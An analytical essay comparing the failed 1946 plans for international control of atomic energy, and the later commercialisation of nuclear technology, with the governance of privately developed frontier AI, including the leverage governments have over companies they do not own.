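# How private, commercial AI development affects international control, compared with the secret atomic programme

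## The atomic monopoly, today's AI companies and the argument that links them

International control of a technology means that states agree to limit what each of them may build or use, and set up institutions to check on one another. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand over its bombs and bomb factories to an international authority if every other country accepted the same rules, but this attempt at international control failed. Some researchers and policymakers now want comparable controls on artificial intelligence, and they often cite the atomic precedent. However, a government built the bomb in secret with public money, whereas competing private companies build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them. People disagree about whether that makes international control harder or easier to achieve.

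A *lead* is the time or margin by which one country or company is ahead of its rivals in a technology. The American lead in atomic weapons lasted about four years, counting from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. An *international regime* is a set of rules agreed between states, together with the institutions that monitor and enforce them. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. The developer has no practical way of getting the weights back after releasing them.

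### The monopoly and the plans of 1946

The United States authorised its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, in late 1941. Britain later merged its own programme into the American one as a junior partner. The US government paid for the work, owned the plants and the finished weapons, and kept the programme secret, although Soviet spies obtained some of the information. Private companies took part as contractors.

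In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known member. The other three came from business: the president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company and vice-presidents of Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

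The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and thorium, or control them under lease, wherever they occurred in useful quantities. The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that simply outlawed the bomb, and they did not believe international inspectors could make such a treaty work. The Authority would run the mines and refineries, and it alone would carry on the activities the consultants classed as dangerous, meaning those with a military application. Countries could do safer work, such as research and power generation, under the Authority's licence. For fuel they would get material that the consultants wrongly thought chemists could make useless for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would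 alert the others and would not have all the plants.

The most useful part of the Acheson-Lilienthal report for a comparison with AI is its section on the transition to international control, which lists what the American lead consisted of: bombs, factories, raw materials, a large group of skilled people, theory, and the know-how that comes only from having made atomic weapons. The United States shared part of this, mainly theory and raw materials, with Britain and Canada. The report's consultants sorted the American position into knowledge and physical facilities. They expected it to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever Washington did, and they sketched how to hand it over in stages.

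The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then industrial production, and finally work on explosives. The United States would disclose information in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. Neither the committee nor the consultants set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Because plants would remain on American soil throughout, the Americans would still be ahead if the transition broke down halfway.

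President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch used his power to make policy, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what he changed. The paper studies the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and similar technologies.

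Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on penalties. Baruch's speech to the Commission, *The Baruch Plan*, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and he wanted to deny permanent members of the Security Council a veto over it. He also made the sequence of steps stricter. The consultants' scheme already dealt with American bombs last, and Baruch put a survey of Soviet resources first, with no comparable American step at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted and then walk away. His remaining change, less discussed but relevant here, took mining and refining away from the Authority and left them to private industry. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have wanted partly to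 protect the independence of private companies and partly to avoid looking like somebody else's messenger.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan with the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would set penalties in its own law, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the American version. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, argued that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, which were American ignorance of how far Soviet atomic science had got and of how much uranium and thorium the country had. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Inspectors could also have picked out targets for a preventive attack, and the United States and its allies dominated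 the United Nations. Stalin's decision of August 1945 to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible lay behind all these objections. The historian David Holloway, writing about papers from Stalin's personal archive in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, found that Stalin did agree in November 1946 to add permanent international control, with inspection bodies, to the Soviet position, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet proposals for leaving it out. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable, and quotes Gromyko, forty years later, saying he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

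On 31 December 1946 ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so in practice they had no chance of being adopted.

American support was also weak. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, recounts that Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while its conventional forces were going home and Soviet troops stayed in Europe. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, many officials believed that the monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage and would last for years, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The most basic cause, in their account, was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure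 the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, a problem that had little to do with personalities. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

### The AI industry in late 2026

An inventory of AI like the consultants' would show more than one owner. In December 2026 the strongest models on the market come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released, so comparing public products is probably the wrong way to measure a lead.

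Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest of the three AI developers to use as an example because it has just disclosed its finances. It filed a public prospectus in October 2026 ahead of a planned Nasdaq listing (Revell, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, 2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it has no advertising business and no plan for one (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the 2024 figure (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models, and much of the growth came from businesses that wanted help with writing software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* in June.

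The costs are of the same order. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 and has a computing bill of $518 billion. A company with commitments on that scale has to keep selling. Rijo counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic owes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, and all three resell Anthropic's models. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. It does not publish its share, but Fortune (2026) cites estimates in the mid-to-high teens per cent. Google, meanwhile, competes with Anthropic at the frontier. Because the same few companies act as supplier, reseller, shareholder and rival, it is hard to say who "has" the technology, even before any government is involved.

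Governments are among Anthropic's owners. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* names GIC and Temasek, both investment companies of the Singaporean state, among the significant investors. They hold shares as a pension fund might, which gives them no power to offer Claude in international negotiations. The prospectus lists Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors, as AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

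### Proposals to turn an AI lead into security

Several writers have suggested that whoever is ahead in AI could use their lead time to build lasting security arrangements. The boldest version is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the Baruch Plan in arguing that a power with a large enough advantage in AI might use it to set up a single, benign world order.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more defensive proposal in *Reframing superintelligence* (2019). Drexler treats advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, whereas Bostrom had pictured a single agent with its own goals. Drexler then distinguishes two things that people tend to confuse. A "supercapability" is an ability far beyond anything available today. A "superpower", in Bostrom's sense, is an ability that substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster, so at most one party can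 have it at any moment. The technology supplies supercapabilities, but whether anyone gets a superpower depends on the size of their lead over everyone else.

Drexler expects very capable AI services to arrive before dangerous autonomous agents do, and wants people to use the interval to prepare defences. They would run design contests between attackers and defenders, in simulations that could favour the attackers in quality while giving the defenders a very large advantage in quantity, and use the results to install well-resourced security systems before anyone needed them. They would then maintain enough surveillance to cap the physical harm any untrustworthy party could do, and enough force to stop it. Drexler hopes for security services that are impartial, purely defensive, and effective regardless of what any hostile party wants.

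The head start in this scheme is over a danger, and Drexler does not assign that head start to a particular country. But somebody has to own the services, and other states have to believe that the services are impartial. Drexler leaves open how the interests of powerful and cautious actors might align behind such a transition, and the 1946 talks broke down over a similar question.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), describes two further proposals. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and together keep essential inputs, above all advanced chips, from non-members. Membership is attractive only while the members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, so this proposal too depends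 on a lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) returned directly to the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They also suggested an adapted version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, under rules on its use and with a duty to share the benefits.

### The argument

Set next to the state of the industry, these proposals run into an objection, which in its plainest form goes like this:

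1. To turn a lead into an international regime, somebody must hold the lead in a way that lets them offer it, share it or withhold it.
2. In 1946 one government held the atomic lead in that way.
3. No government holds frontier AI in that way.
4. The companies that do hold it have incentives to compete, publish and sell, and these incentives weaken controls or lead the companies to resist them.

Therefore an international regime is harder to build for frontier AI than it was for atomic energy.

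The opening premise assumes that a government can bargain only with something it can both transfer and withhold. Baruch could offer to transfer the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford because his government owned them, and he could make the offer conditional because his government could also keep them. An open-weight model is the clearest example of a lead, or part of one, that its developer can no longer withhold from anybody.

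The claim about 1946 is true with some qualifications. Britain and Canada had a share in the theory and the raw materials, competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and the consultants said openly that the monopoly would not last. But only the United States had the factories, the bombs and the experience of making them, and that was enough to bargain with.

Zaidi and Dafoe are usually cited for the claim that no government holds frontier AI. They wrote in 2021 that the private sector does most of the development and is likely to go on advancing the science whatever governments do. Nothing in the Anthropic prospectus suggests otherwise. But the premise is about ownership and possession, and governments can also control what companies make by passing laws, restricting exports and, in an emergency, taking property. It is harder than the premise implies to judge whether those powers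 give diplomats something they could promise to a rival state.

The claim about incentives is the least secure of the four. It has some support from 1946, when Baruch made room for private mining and refining even though there was hardly any atomic industry to protect. But companies can also want rules. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A company that cannot insure itself against the worst outcome has a reason to want its competitors under the same restraints, at least if it can be sure that the restraints bind everyone. The same company has incentives both to sell and to seek protection, and the premise covers only the first.

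### The opposing case

The simplest reply is that the American monopoly did not produce an international control regime, even though the United States had everything a monopoly holder is supposed to need under the argument. A defender can answer that a holder was only ever meant to be necessary, not sufficient, and this is logically correct. But the case the argument was built on still provides no example of a monopoly leading to a regime.

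The American monopoly may also have made international control harder to achieve. It made the order of concessions almost impossible to agree on, because the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had only information. It also led many American officials to think they could safely wait. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity between the superpowers in both nuclear and conventional forces among the circumstances in which control might have succeeded, since equals would have found it easier to identify a symmetrical bargain. Similarly, Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. If so, an AI lead spread over several companies and more than one country might be a better starting point for international control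 than a lead held by a single actor.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The 1968 treaty was much more limited than Baruch's proposal because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so its success doesn't show that parity would have saved his plan. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe their own scenarios as distant and say they would have required radically different circumstances.

Another reply is that commerce brings the openness that the 1940s lacked. Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI as more international, more widely held and more public than nuclear technology was. They also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less completely opposed. In their account, secrecy did damage in 1946 because the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies might steal. This belief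 helped opponents of international control, although scientists repeatedly explained that no such secret existed. Companies that sell the same product in many countries, and have shareholders in several, may give governments some common interests that Truman and Stalin did not have.

Many differences on the same list make control harder. AI is already worth a great deal of money, so restraint costs more than it did when the economic value of atomic energy was a guess. The barriers to entry are also lower. States can detect nuclear tests from outside, but they have no equally convenient way to detect AI development. A country with a nuclear force that can survive a first strike gains little from further bombs, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Openness may well reduce suspicion, but it also reduces what anyone can withhold, and there is no particular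 reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and lists five differences between the two technologies that come up consistently. One is the "dominant role of private industry versus early state control". The others are that AI is software while nuclear technology is physical, that AI moves much faster, that it is very hard to monitor, and that there is no shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima. Hatz cites two works for the difference in ownership, but does not count how many of the 43 mention it or rank it against the other four. The selection also favours writers who find the nuclear case worth studying, because Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. None of this shows that private ownership is what makes AI hard to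 control, since AI would still be software even if a government owned every frontier laboratory in its territory.

Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite the differences. In his view, learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, and the boldness of the 1946 plans makes it easier to discuss bold plans now. The review also reports that Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for governing AI through its computing hardware, because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. If they are right, a state could have something to offer or withhold without owning any models. They also note that the parallel with uranium is limited, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and hardware controls may not restrict a model at all once its weights are public.

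## How nuclear technology itself became a commercial industry

Private companies did much of the work that gave the United States its atomic monopoly, and about ten years after the 1946 talks failed, some of them were selling reactors abroad. The premise that one government held the atomic lead therefore fits the years from 1946 to 1954 closely but later years much less well, and the international rules that have lasted all come from those later years.

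### Contractors with a single customer

The Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, who hired industrial companies to build and run the plants. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, the chemical company DuPont agreed to design and build a pilot plutonium plant in Tennessee, and then to design, build and operate the full-scale one at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont insisted on making no profit and taking no patents, and asked the government to protect it against losses. The contract covered its costs and added a fixed fee of one dollar. Any unspent allowance for overheads went back to the government.

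The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) explains that DuPont accepted these unusual terms because critics had branded it a war profiteer for the gunpowder it made in the First World War, and it did not want to go through that again. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the company also vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. It did leave Hanford, but it returned a few years later to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont would again receive a fee of one dollar and hand over all patents and discoveries.

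Other companies took on other parts of the work. Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, designed the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the two main forms of uranium by pumping a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Union Carbide ran K-25, and one of its subsidiaries bought American uranium ore. According to the official history of the Manhattan District, the Army's organisation for the project, the District's lawyers added a clause to all new contracts assigning patent rights to the government, and renegotiated the old contracts.

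Under DuPont's contract, the government owned the factory, the plutonium and the inventions, and decided how much plutonium to make. DuPont had no capital of its own to recover and nothing to sell to other customers, at home or abroad, so it had little reason to object if Washington gave the whole enterprise away. Two of the five consultants who proposed doing so in 1946 were vice-presidents of Monsanto and General Electric. Monsanto was running the Oak Ridge laboratory at the time, and General Electric took over Hanford later that year. It is hard to imagine executives of today's AI companies proposing the same for their own models.

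Uranium ore was different because the government had to deal with a seller. Washington gained control of raw materials partly by outspending everyone else in a small market. Edgar Sengier, director of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of exceptionally rich Congolese ore to a warehouse on Staten Island to keep it from the Germans. He offered it to American officials in the spring of 1942 and waited months for an answer. Groves's deputy bought all of it in September, along with another 3,000 tons from the mine, and the United States and Britain later set up a joint trust to buy thousands of tons more.

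### The Act of 1946

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, about seven weeks after Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and wrote wartime practice into law. The Commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It also owned every plant able to make enough of that material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who already held fissile material lost ownership of it and was compensated. Americans could not take part in producing it abroad, even indirectly. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore, and the Commission could requisition what it needed.

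Congress also removed most of the incentive to invent for profit. It banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, revoked existing ones with compensation, and gave inventors sixty days to report such discoveries to the Commission. Patents require publication, so the ban helped preserve secrecy as well as prevent private ownership. Anyone who leaked secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

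Under section 10 of the Act, the United States would exchange no information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. This ended the wartime exchange with Britain. But under section 8, if the United States later joined an international arrangement, through a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement approved by Congress, any conflicting part of the Act would lose its force, and the Commission would have to give "maximum effect" to the arrangement's policies.

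Congress included a clause in the Act that allowed a treaty to override the state monopoly. The clause may have mattered less than it appears to, because in American law a later treaty that applies directly overrides an earlier statute anyway. But the Commission and anyone who did business with it could see from the clause that their rights might not survive a successful negotiation. The clause remained after the monopoly ended, and the version of the Act in force in 2024 still had a section on the effect of international arrangements.

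For eight years, then, the second premise was almost entirely true. Idaho National Laboratory, in its history of the Idaho reactor testing station, says someone once called the government's nuclear monopoly an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy. The government used that monopoly almost entirely for weapons. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), an Energy Department history, found that military work took nearly all of the country's atomic resources between 1946 and 1952 and that uranium was too scarce for civilian reactors. The main exception was radioisotopes, the radioactive by-products that doctors and researchers use, which the United States sent to friendly countries in the late 1940s (Krige, *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*).

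No international control existed during these years. Under the government's own law, a treaty would have taken precedence, and industry had no commercial reason to resist one, so business interests cannot explain the failure to agree on one in 1946.

### Bringing in private industry

By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested several bombs. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations that December, Eisenhower (1953) admitted that the American monopoly had ended years before and predicted that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually have the same knowledge. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency to store and allocate for electricity, medicine and farming. He thought the plan was attractive because it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue that had stalled earlier talks.

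Baruch had offered to give up the bomb itself, whereas Eisenhower offered fuel and civilian know-how. Holl and colleagues write that Eisenhower regarded American nuclear science as "wasting assets", because other countries would develop the same abilities themselves, and so he wanted to get political and commercial benefits from it while he could. One official described the programme to Nelson Rockefeller, then an assistant to the President, as an atomic Marshall Plan. In *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, the historian Mara Drogan (2011) argues that the government meant the programme to calm fears of the bomb, help American business and strengthen alliances, and never intended it as disarmament.

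The law of 1946 blocked commercial development, so Congress replaced it with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The new act let private companies own reactors under licences of up to forty years, but the government kept ownership of the enriched uranium they used as fuel. The Commission could set terms for using the fuel to ensure that no user was able to build a weapon. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back the fuel and order a private plant to operate, paying compensation for any damage. Companies under foreign ownership or control could not get a licence.

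Under Section 123, the United States could share material, equipment or secret data with another country only after that country's government guaranteed that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, would not use what it received for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it on without permission. The President had to find that the deal posed no unreasonable risk, and a congressional committee had thirty days to review it. An American company could therefore sell a reactor abroad only after the buyer's government had made these promises to the American government. Most of the later international system grew out of promises like these.

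Private demand was weak at first, and the government had to create much of the industry it was licensing. The Commission owned the reactor at the first full-scale American nuclear power plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The reactor was adapted from a design for an aircraft carrier, and the local utility provided the site and the turbines. In later projects companies owned the reactors, while the Commission paid for research and lent them fuel, charging only for what they used up. Holl and colleagues describe a "Shippingport dilemma", in which government help made the industry less private, but reducing that help left the government less able to steer it. Some Democrats wanted the government to build six large plants itself, arguing that the country was losing a race with the Soviet Union. The House defeated their bill by only twelve votes in 1956.

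Reactor manufacturers also wanted protection against the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, the government promised up to a further $500 million, and the law capped the total that victims could claim. Anthropic's warning about insurance might lead the company to favour common restraints, but the nuclear companies, in a similar position, asked for an indemnity instead.

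The last step came in 1964, when Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The act gave up the government's title to civilian fuel and set a timetable for ending the old leases by mid-1973. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) said that federal ownership no longer suited a growing industry, and that the government would keep the control it needed for its responsibilities at home and abroad. Congress wrote the same idea into the law by making it a purpose of nuclear regulation to assure the government's ability "to enter into and enforce agreements" with other nations on fissile material and weapons.

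That sentence is probably the most useful part of the nuclear statutes for thinking about AI, because it shows legislators separating ownership of nuclear material from the power to bargain over it. They believed that licences, export permits and the right to requisition would be enough to let the United States make promises about material it did not own. Four years later the United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

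Private companies could own enriched uranium from 1964, but they could not yet make it without the government. The Act that allowed this also let them bring uranium to the Commission's enrichment plants and pay to have it enriched. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile form of uranium and is one of the two main routes to a bomb. The American government still owned every large enrichment plant, so it kept control of this step.

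### Trade and the treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to apply *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that civilian material does not go into weapons. Disagreement over these procedures had prolonged negotiations with the Soviet Union. When he signed the 1954 Act, Eisenhower announced that he would go ahead without the Soviets if necessary, but they ratified the Agency's statute in May 1957. The US Senate approved it later and required congressional approval for every transfer of American nuclear material to the Agency.

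American officials also kept most of the trade outside the Agency. They preferred to deal with one country at a time, which gave them more leverage, and by 1961 they had signed 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research with 37 countries and West Berlin. They gave their strongest support to Euratom, the joint nuclear programme of six western European countries, where they expected American manufacturers to make sales. Holl and colleagues report that each agreement had its own safeguards. By the early 1960s, dozens of governments had therefore agreed in writing to conditions on peaceful nuclear help because they wanted something the United States could supply.

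The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this a general rule. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others get the bomb. The other members promised not to acquire it and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Jonathan Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* (2022) lists this right among the treaty's main terms, along with a promise by the five to work towards eliminating their own arsenals. West Germany and Japan, which had nuclear industries to protect, bargained hard over how much inspectors could see.

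In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa did not sign either, and several of them had weapons programmes. Inspectors checked only what governments declared. Even so, membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975 and is now 191. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, whereas nine have them today.

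### Sales that spread the means

Nuclear trade made safeguards acceptable, but it also spread the equipment for making bombs. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. These supplies were more government aid than commerce, but purely commercial cases soon followed.

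The United States had been almost the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. In the summer of 1974 the Commission ran out of enrichment capacity and stopped taking new orders, which left foreign utilities unsure of their fuel supply. Brazil, which was already buying a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, turned to West Germany. In June 1975 the two governments agreed a deal for up to eight reactors, together with technology for enrichment and for *reprocessing*, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Brazil could then have made its own fuel, and potentially the material for bombs. The plants were to be under IAEA safeguards, but Brazil was outside the treaty and American officials objected strongly. West Germany kept to the contract. Brazil finished only one reactor under it, decades later, while its navy developed centrifuges in a separate and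 initially secret programme.

French engineers had contracts to supply reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. Both deals included safeguards, but a country that can separate plutonium under inspection can later expel the inspectors and keep the plant.

The exporting governments responded by trying to stop undercutting one another. A committee of suppliers had just drawn up a "trigger list" of items that nobody should export without IAEA safeguards. From 1975 a smaller group, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, met privately in London to agree on rules for sensitive technology. It included the Soviet Union and France, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The guidelines the suppliers published in 1978 were voluntary and asked only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but by then France and West Germany had each announced that they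 would stop such sales.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the episode as part of a general pattern. When sellers have no cartel to regulate transfers, more of them enter the market and compete harder, and buyers get better access to the means of making weapons. An effective cartel stops this, as do outside powers strong enough to block the sales. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union blocked sales during the Cold War, and their ability to do so may now be weakening.

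The guidelines were designed for sales of whole plants and did much less to stop people buying parts. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up the enrichment company Urenco under a 1970 treaty so that they could sell enriched uranium without depending on the Americans. Urenco used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that do the same job as K-25 with far less space and electricity. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, where he had access to centrifuge designs and helped to translate technical documents from German. When he went home at the end of 1975, he took copied designs and equally useful information about the companies that made the components.

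Pakistan bought many of its centrifuge parts from European firms. Much of this trade was legal or close to it, because export control lists covered complete centrifuges better than the valves, special steels and electrical equipment that go into them. A. Q. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Soviet spies stole secrets from Los Alamos while it was under military guard, so theft alone does not make the case against commerce. Unlike those spies, Khan could buy equipment from an existing market. Urenco's partners relied on ordinary subcontractors that had other customers, so a buyer who knew their names could place orders. DuPont also used subcontractors at Hanford, but the country had only one customer for plutonium equipment.

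### Trade or superpower pressure

On one reading of this history, commerce made the treaty possible. Poor and middle-sized countries had no reason to accept inspection without getting something in return, and they wanted reactors and fuel. Without a civilian industry, the United States would have had only threats and military alliances to persuade them with. The order of events fits this reading, since the bilateral agreements with their no-weapons guarantees came first and the treaty extended those guarantees to everyone.

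But countries had traded nuclear technology for more than ten years before the treaty, and trade alone had not produced one. The rival view is that the treaty came from a change in the superpowers' interests in the 1960s, and that trade mainly gave more countries the means to build a bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, in a review forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF, particularly emphasises the Soviet Union's gradual arrival at nuclear parity with the United States and its worry about West German access to nuclear weapons. Each superpower could then discipline its own allies. The United States could tell an ally that American protection depended on giving up the bomb, and the Soviet Union could simply suppress any such plans in eastern Europe.

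Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two views in a formal theory. They argue that the spread of nuclear weapons can be widely prevented only if the superpowers jointly coerce the states that refuse the bargain, and that this is practical only if most states find the bargain acceptable and comply voluntarily. They tested the theory against how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke it, and found support. On their account, trade won the cooperation of the many countries that were not especially keen on a bomb, which left few enough countries to coerce for pressure to be practical.

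The two French reprocessing contracts make a useful comparison because the seller and the product were the same but the buyers were in very different positions. South Korea depended on American troops and on American finance for its reactors. Washington made clear that both were at risk, and Seoul gave up the plant in early 1976. Pakistan had no such protector. France eventually withdrew from its contract with Pakistan, also under American pressure, but Pakistan went on to build the bomb with Khan's centrifuges. Washington cut off aid over the programme in 1979, then resumed it when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Both outcomes depended on how much each country needed the United States and how much the United States cared about the bomb compared with its other aims, not on access to peaceful technology.

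On balance, the evidence suggests that the superpowers mattered most in the hard cases and that commerce played a supporting role in the easier ones. More recent history also fits this view. When the treaty's original 25-year term ran out in 1995, *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the other members to extend it indefinitely, which the two superpowers together had failed to achieve during the Cold War. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that growing rivalry between the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the non-proliferation system. Reactors and fuel are still on offer, so that offer does not seem to be what held the system together.

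However, the United States could put pressure on other countries' nuclear plans partly because it was the main supplier of fuel. Its influence weakened when the Commission stopped taking new orders and Brazil turned to another supplier. A commercial lead gives a government leverage as long as customers have no good alternative.

### How much of this applies to AI

A government can make binding promises about a technology without owning it, and this is the finding that carries over most easily to AI. After 1964 the United States controlled civilian fuel through licences and export permits. Similar controls are possible for AI in principle. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), de La Bruyère and Picarsic recommend the 1954 Act as a model because it encouraged commercial growth under a single federal regulator, though they are concerned with American leadership rather than agreement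 with rivals.

The market for power reactors was also far easier to supervise than the market for AI. A handful of companies in a few countries made the reactors. The buyers were utilities, many of them state-owned, and their governments usually backed the purchase and signed the guarantees. Each sale took years to negotiate, and a finished reactor stays in place and needs fuel for decades. An AI company can take on thousands of business customers across many countries in a month, without any of their governments giving a guarantee. Governments could require such guarantees for the largest sales of computing or model access, but they could not negotiate a section 123 agreement for every subscription.

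Fuel leasing has a closer parallel in AI. Under the 1954 Act, the user could use the fuel, but the Commission kept title to it and could take it back. Similarly, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is more like Khan's drawings, because its developer cannot recall it.

Robichaud thinks computing power is the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because large computing centres are expensive and visible. But when the American government let private companies own nuclear fuel, it still owned the enrichment plants, whereas private companies own the factories that make advanced chips and most of the computing centres that use them. He also points out that the IAEA could work from an agreed understanding of which nuclear activities were dangerous, and that no such agreement exists for AI, where people worry about civilian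 systems as much as military ones. This contrast is easy to exaggerate. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes that most nuclear crises were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that governments settled the present lines through long negotiation.

The American government at first controlled all nuclear technology, then gave up that control in stages, letting companies own reactors and later fuel. It attached conditions at each stage, and companies accepted them because they were gaining something in return. AI companies do not need such permission to enter the business. A government that wanted the same powers over AI would have to take them from companies that already own their models and have customers, investors and lawyers.

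## What governments can promise on behalf of companies they do not own

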